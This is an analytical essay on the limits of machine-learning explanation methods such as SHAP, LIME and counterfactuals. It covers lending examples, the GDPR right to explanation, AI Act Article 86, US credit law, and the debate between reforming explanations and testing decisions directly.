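Verma and colleagues want explanation tools to become interactive. The developer would receive an explanation with suggested changes, revise the model, look at the new explanation and repeat this "until satisfaction". This stopping rule is weak because a developer could stop when the explanation looks sensible and still have a bad model, particularly since people tend to prefer explanations that match their intuition. In the truck example, a better test would be whether the revised model recognises empty trucks it has never seen.

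The proposal also doesn't specify who may make which changes. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can retrain a model, while a safety expert may want to impose a rule without having the authority to retrain it. They also cite evidence from language models that understanding a model doesn't necessarily make it easier to control. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more readable parts, have proved worse at steering models than simpler techniques.

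There was at least one worked example of using explanations for monitoring before 2021. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to monitor a hospital's model over time, explaining the model's errors instead of its predictions to show which features were making it worse. But practitioners don't seem to rank explanation high among the things they want from monitoring. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Explainability received 4% of the votes for what to monitor, compared with 12% for the model's performance. Among desired improvements, recommended fixes received 12% and explanations of a problem's causes 7%. The gap between fixes and explanations is small, but it fits the complaint in Challenge 6 that developers need a remedy as well as an explanation.

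### Whether counterfactuals work as advice

Verma and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they say "give actionable suggestions to the end-users". Verma and Dickerson are much less confident in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning: Challenges Revisited*, a companion paper they posted with Hines on the same day. The three write that industry has yet to adopt counterfactuals widely, and they list twelve obstacles.

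One of their examples, which they credit to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), concerns a lender whose model considers income and years in the current job. The model refuses an applicant and the counterfactual recommends a higher income. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets "years in job" to zero, and the model refuses again. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the lender adds the income in thousands of pounds to three times the years in the job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60:

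| | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First application | £40,000 | 5 | 40 + 15 = 55 | refused |
| Counterfactual | £45,000 | 5 | 45 + 15 = 60 | approved |
| After changing jobs | £48,000 | 0 | 48 + 0 = 48 | refused |

The applicant earned more than the counterfactual required but ended up further from qualifying for the loan. The counterfactual was still true, because it described only the case where income rose and everything else stayed the same. It would also score perfectly on validity and sparsity.

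The lender lacked a structural causal model, a set of equations for how features affect one another. One equation would set "years in job" to zero when the applicant changes employers. Another might add a few years to the applicant's age when they earn a degree. Verma, Dickerson and Hines consider a complete causal model almost impossible to obtain, but they think a partial one is enough for meaningful advice. The usual data don't help much because they record what people were like but not what happened to them after they changed something.

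The companion paper offers two remedies for the job-change problem. The lender could say what must not change, so that the applicant would know to ask for a raise instead of leaving. Or the applicant could describe the plan and see the model's decision before acting. The second remedy creates a privacy risk, because someone who can query a model many times may be able to infer things about the people in its training data.

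Even good advice can become outdated, because banks update their models frequently. Suppose the applicant stays, gets the raise to £45,000 and reapplies a year later with a score of 63, but the lender has raised the threshold to 65. The lender then refuses the applicant despite having its advice followed. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to approve some loans that are too risky according to its newer model.

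Causation is a more serious problem in medicine. A doctor told Hong and colleagues that fixing a patient's heart rate doesn't mean the disease is fixed. A counterfactual that recommended a lower heart rate might correctly describe how to reduce the model's estimate of risk, but following it might not help the patient.

Counterfactuals work best where a change has no side effects. One organisation in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* hoped to use them to find errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and tell people how to fix those errors. Correcting one box on a form doesn't usually alter the others. For loans and medical treatment, the claim that counterfactuals give people actionable advice is too strong. The companion paper's wording, that they "aim to" do so, is more accurate.

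### Who explanations are for

The paper's seventh challenge is that the people who need explanations, including doctors, lawyers, auditors and customers, rarely help to design them. Verma and colleagues want studies of how well different groups understand explanations.

The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* show that, around 2019, most deployed explanations served engineers who were checking their own models. Of the eight deployments the paper tabulates, five were for engineers, three were for professionals such as loan officers, and none was for the people affected by the decisions. One firm generated Shapley values for lenders' models. Risk analysts and loan officers used these values, but applicants were not yet shown them as reasons for a decision. Organisations held back partly because explanations often contradicted their own experts, and partly because of delays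 and privacy. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network, so they may not have been typical.

Consulting users can change what a company shows them. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that a list of the ten most important features "just doesn't help at all", because doctors wanted to see the five things they always look at. Showing those five next to a prediction is sensible, but they explain the prediction only if the model relied on them.

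Moshkovitz and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on Challenges 3, 4 and 7. They first used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% mainly proposed a new method, 56% tested fidelity and 11% included a study with users. Suh, Smith and colleagues found a far lower figure for user studies, 0.7%, but their keyword search covered a much broader literature. The 11% is uncertain because Moshkovitz and colleagues agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and a 12% error rate could easily distort such a small figure. Such errors could not account for the whole gap between the number of new methods and the number of user studies.

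They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. The main difficulties match the list from 2021 fairly well:

| Difficulty | Share of respondents | Closest challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 2 |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% | 7 |
| Integrating the method into existing workflows | 38.2% | 3 |
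| Computing resources or data | 29.4% | 4 |
| Not knowing which method to choose | 23.5% | 2 |

Explanations may be starting to reach more people, since 29.4% of respondents intended theirs for non-experts. Only 8.8% named regulatory compliance as a goal, although some lenders are legally required to give reasons. Respondents chose a method more often because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

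About three quarters still found explanations helpful, with 44.1% saying the method had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share of people who can't check quality could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Only six respondents (17.6%) worked in industry, while 70.6% were academics, so the survey is weak evidence about companies in particular. Feeling helped doesn't prove much either, since LIME made the fraud analysts more confident but no more accurate. Eight of the 34 respondents had never checked whether their explanations were correct.

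## Whether explanations can hold a company to account

The paper's eighth challenge is that companies have too little reason to explain their models. Verma and colleagues name two motives, regulation and reputation, and think regulation is weak because the law is vague and enforcement is lax. That leaves reputation as the main motive, especially in the United States. Small and mid-sized firms also lack the resources to do much. Verma and colleagues want stronger incentives but don't say what a better law would require.

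The legal evidence in "Pitfalls of Explainable ML" is thin. For Europe, the paper relies on one article about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. For the US, it cites an article on a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and points out that the programme's principles aren't binding. But DARPA funds research and has no authority over banks. The paper doesn't mention credit law, the American law that matters most here.

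### The right to an explanation in Europe

When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, the GDPR lets that person ask for human intervention, state their view, contest the decision and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation of the articles but isn't legally binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore creates no such right, and Verma and colleagues adopted their view. That was a reasonable position in 2021, when the question was still open.

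The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result.

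The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, since most people could follow neither. The company must meet this requirement even if its model is complex. The Court suggested that a company might meet it by telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

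The ruling is less helpful on how to tell whether an explanation is true. Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. Yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court handling the case suspected that the information was false, and worried that the right would be useless if nobody could check whether companies were telling the truth. An expert it had appointed wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to her and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

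The Court of Justice held that the firm would have to explain any difference between the two results, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. So the authority or court may be able to check an explanation that the customer can't.

The case also supports the complaint about lax enforcement. An Austrian court issued a final ruling against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The firm provided no further information, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough. The woman went back to court, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the original decision. Part of the delay came from waiting for a judgment in a related case. Few people would fight this long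 over a €10 phone contract, though one dispute can't show how well authorities enforce the GDPR in general.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has added a second right. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide them. The right covers most of the Act's list of high-risk uses, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

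Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR still mainly governs fully automated loan refusals. Article 86 adds most when a person makes the final decision using a model's output, as many loan officers do. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical impact because it overlaps with other EU law and covers only high-risk systems.

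Most of the AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these uses as high-risk. Until then no system counts as high-risk. The European Commission acknowledged in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime.

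Some lenders may have longer to comply, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this rule could let a bank keep an old model and owe no explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe one under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

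### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to know the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The duty to give reasons has no exception for complicated models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that rely on them must be able to validate the approximation. The agency can withdraw this guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

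Verma and colleagues are therefore wrong about American lenders, for whom explanation is a legal requirement as well as a matter of reputation. They nearly admit this under Challenge 7, where they write that government regulation has made explainability "crucial" in finance. Their claim is more plausible for industries without a similar duty. It also fits the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which few respondents, most of them academics, named compliance as a goal.

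### When the company and the applicant want different things

Stricter enforcement would make companies give more explanations, but it would hold them to account only if those explanations helped outsiders discover bad decisions. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), a team from computer science, law and philosophy, argue that local post-hoc explanations, such as counterfactuals and those from LIME and SHAP, wouldn't help outsiders do this.

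The argument by Bordt and colleagues starts from conflicts of interest. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, perhaps as discriminatory, so it has a reason to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, whether or not it is informative. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. They contrast it with cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, such as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it.

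Bordt and colleagues accept that many uses of explanation are cooperative, and they think post-hoc explanations can be valuable in those cases. The criticism doesn't apply to most of the deployments in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, because they were for engineers. Even a lender and an applicant share some interests, since the lender profits from customers who repay. But their interests conflict when the applicant suspects discrimination, which is where the law matters most.

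Bordt and colleagues also consider whether fear of losing trust would keep companies honest. We learn to trust a human expert by testing their explanations over many years. Someone refused a loan may deal with the lender only once and have no way to test its explanation, so the lender may lose nothing by misleading them.

### Many explanations for one refusal

A company can mislead an applicant without saying anything false, because many explanations fit the same decision. In the loan example, where the lender refuses only people with both low income and high debt, SHAP divided the refusal equally between the two when the reference person had neither. Suppose the lender instead picks a reference person who has a normal income but already has high debt:

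| Features taken from the applicant | Features taken from the reference person | Model output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | normal income and high debt | 0 |
| low income | high debt | 1 |
| high debt | normal income | 0 |
| low income and high debt | none | 1 |

This gives the Shapley values

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

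Income now gets all the blame and debt gets none, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. With a reference person who has low income and low debt, debt would get all the blame. All these attributions are correct Shapley values, but they differ because each compares the applicant with a different person.

Any feature that the applicant shares with the reference person gets zero, because swapping two identical values changes nothing. This could hide discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses people with low incomes only if they are women. If the lender compares a refused woman with a woman on a normal income, SHAP assigns 1 to income and 0 to sex. The lender could truthfully report that sex had a SHAP value of zero. Bordt and colleagues constructed a similar example with two groups, in which switching the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution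 from one feature to another.

The reference group is only one source of ambiguity. On census data, Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's predicted income and got four markedly different attributions. They also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in a German credit dataset with 20 features. A lender could tell an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that a different address would have done so too.

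The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. In a test on a typical individual from the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model worked for another. In the most troubling example, Bordt and colleagues trained one model properly on breast cancer data, reaching 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking explanation is no evidence that a model learned anything.

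These illustrations use small public datasets, so they can't show how often a real lender would find a convenient alternative. Some of the variation is also harmless, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and faithful explanations should then differ. The variation becomes a problem because the company chooses both the model and the explanation.

### Whether the law could remove the choice

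Bordt and colleagues emphasise that a company can get the explanation that suits it best without cheating, because it can choose among defensible methods, settings and reference groups. Other researchers have shown that companies could also manipulate explanations deliberately.

Lawmakers could respond by prescribing the method and the reference group. In the discrimination example, suppose the law required lenders to use a reference group with equal numbers of men and women, all with normal incomes. SHAP would assign 1/2 to income and 1/2 to sex when comparing the applicant with the men, and 1 to income and 0 to sex when comparing with the women. The averages are 3/4 for income and 1/4 for sex, so the lender could no longer report zero for sex.

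US law goes part of the way. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a points-based scoring system to select its reasons. It can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers, as these invented numbers show:

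| | Points for income | Points for debt | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | – |
| Average of those who just qualified | 24 | 27 | debt (12 points) |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 30 | income (20 points) |

The lender could report both factors if there were only two. But the commentary discourages listing more than four reasons, so when there are dozens of factors, the choice affects which reasons the applicant sees.

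Bordt and colleagues reply that there is no objective basis for preferring one plausible method to another. This reply is weaker than they suggest, because a somewhat arbitrary rule can still stop a company from picking whichever explanation it likes. Their better point is that the company would still choose the model. It could train several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations look best under the official method. An examiner would struggle to argue that a model that performs well is the wrong one. The discriminating lender could also replace sex with another feature that is more common among women.

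### Testing the decisions instead

An applicant usually sees one decision and one explanation, and can't tell what the alternatives were. The customer in Vienna had reason to be suspicious only because the firm sent her a good score after the operator had refused her, a mistake that a more careful company would not have made.

The natural remedy is to give an independent examiner access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that this examiner would do better to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. The examiner could resubmit the refused woman's application with only the sex changed. The lender would approve it, so a single query would expose the discrimination that the SHAP explanation hid. To catch less direct discrimination, the examiner could assemble a separate set of applicants and compare approval rates for men and women, either among all applicants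 or only among those who would repay.

With access to the source code and training data, the examiner could also confirm that the company had implemented its explanation method properly, or retrain the model with different settings. But even full access wouldn't reveal the correct explanation, because a complicated model generally doesn't have a single correct one. Bordt and colleagues admit that such examinations could take a lot of staff and money, and that researchers don't yet know which legal requirements an examiner could verify by querying a model.

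This is a strong case for testing, but their conclusion that explanations become useless goes too far. An examiner has to know what to test for, and explanations can help with that, as LIME did when it exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Bordt and colleagues partly accept this, noting that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods and that what matters is who designs and runs them.

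Testing for discrimination across thousands of applicants also doesn't tell one applicant what happened in their own case. If a bank refused someone because of an error in their credit file, that person needs to know which data the bank used. The bank has little control over this kind of explanation, because the applicant can check the data against their own records.

### Models that need no separate explanation

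The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation on broader grounds. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that no such explanation can be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. If a simple stand-in matches a complicated model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when. This argument is strongest against stand-in models like LIME's. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of the black box, though they can still mislead by leaving things out.

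Rudin also disputes that black boxes are usually more accurate. When the data are tables of meaningful features, such as credit or criminal records, simple models often do about as well. Rudin cites a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

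An interpretable model would remove much of the ambiguity in the loan example. If the lender published its rule, the applicant could see that it rejects people only when they have both low income and high debt, and could check the decision by hand. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research on how they fare when the company and the applicant have opposing interests. The company would still choose the features, and a readable rule can still be discriminatory.

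The main limitation is that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models. A bank may be able to replace its random forest with a short scorecard, but there is no readable equivalent of a large language model. Strictly requiring interpretability would amount to banning such systems. Bordt and colleagues accept this consequence where society is unwilling to give the company any discretion, but acknowledge that it could impede innovation.

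### Reforming explanations or doing without them

Verma et al. and Bordt et al. both want clearer law, but they disagree about what it would achieve. Verma et al. expect legal pressure to make companies adopt explanation tools and invest in improving them, while Bordt et al. expect it to make companies invest in explanations that nobody can contest. Bordt et al. warn that such explanations could be worse than none, because they may persuade people that a decision was objective when it wasn't.

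European lawmakers have so far followed the reformers. They added Article 86 to the AI Act after Bordt and colleagues had criticised an earlier draft. The article doesn't specify how a deployer should produce an explanation or how anyone should verify it. BEUC, an association of European consumer groups, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is the right goal, but the lender in the discrimination example could give a clear and truthful explanation that left the woman it refused with nothing to challenge.

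Bordt and colleagues are more convincing about discrimination, because a company has a strong incentive to choose an explanation that hides it. Verma and colleagues are more convincing about cases where the company would benefit from a better explanation and lacks only the money or motivation to develop one. Neither team tested its prediction about legal pressure. A direct test would compare the explanations lenders give before and after a regulator starts enforcing the duty to explain, and check whether examiners or applicants find more bad decisions with the new ones.
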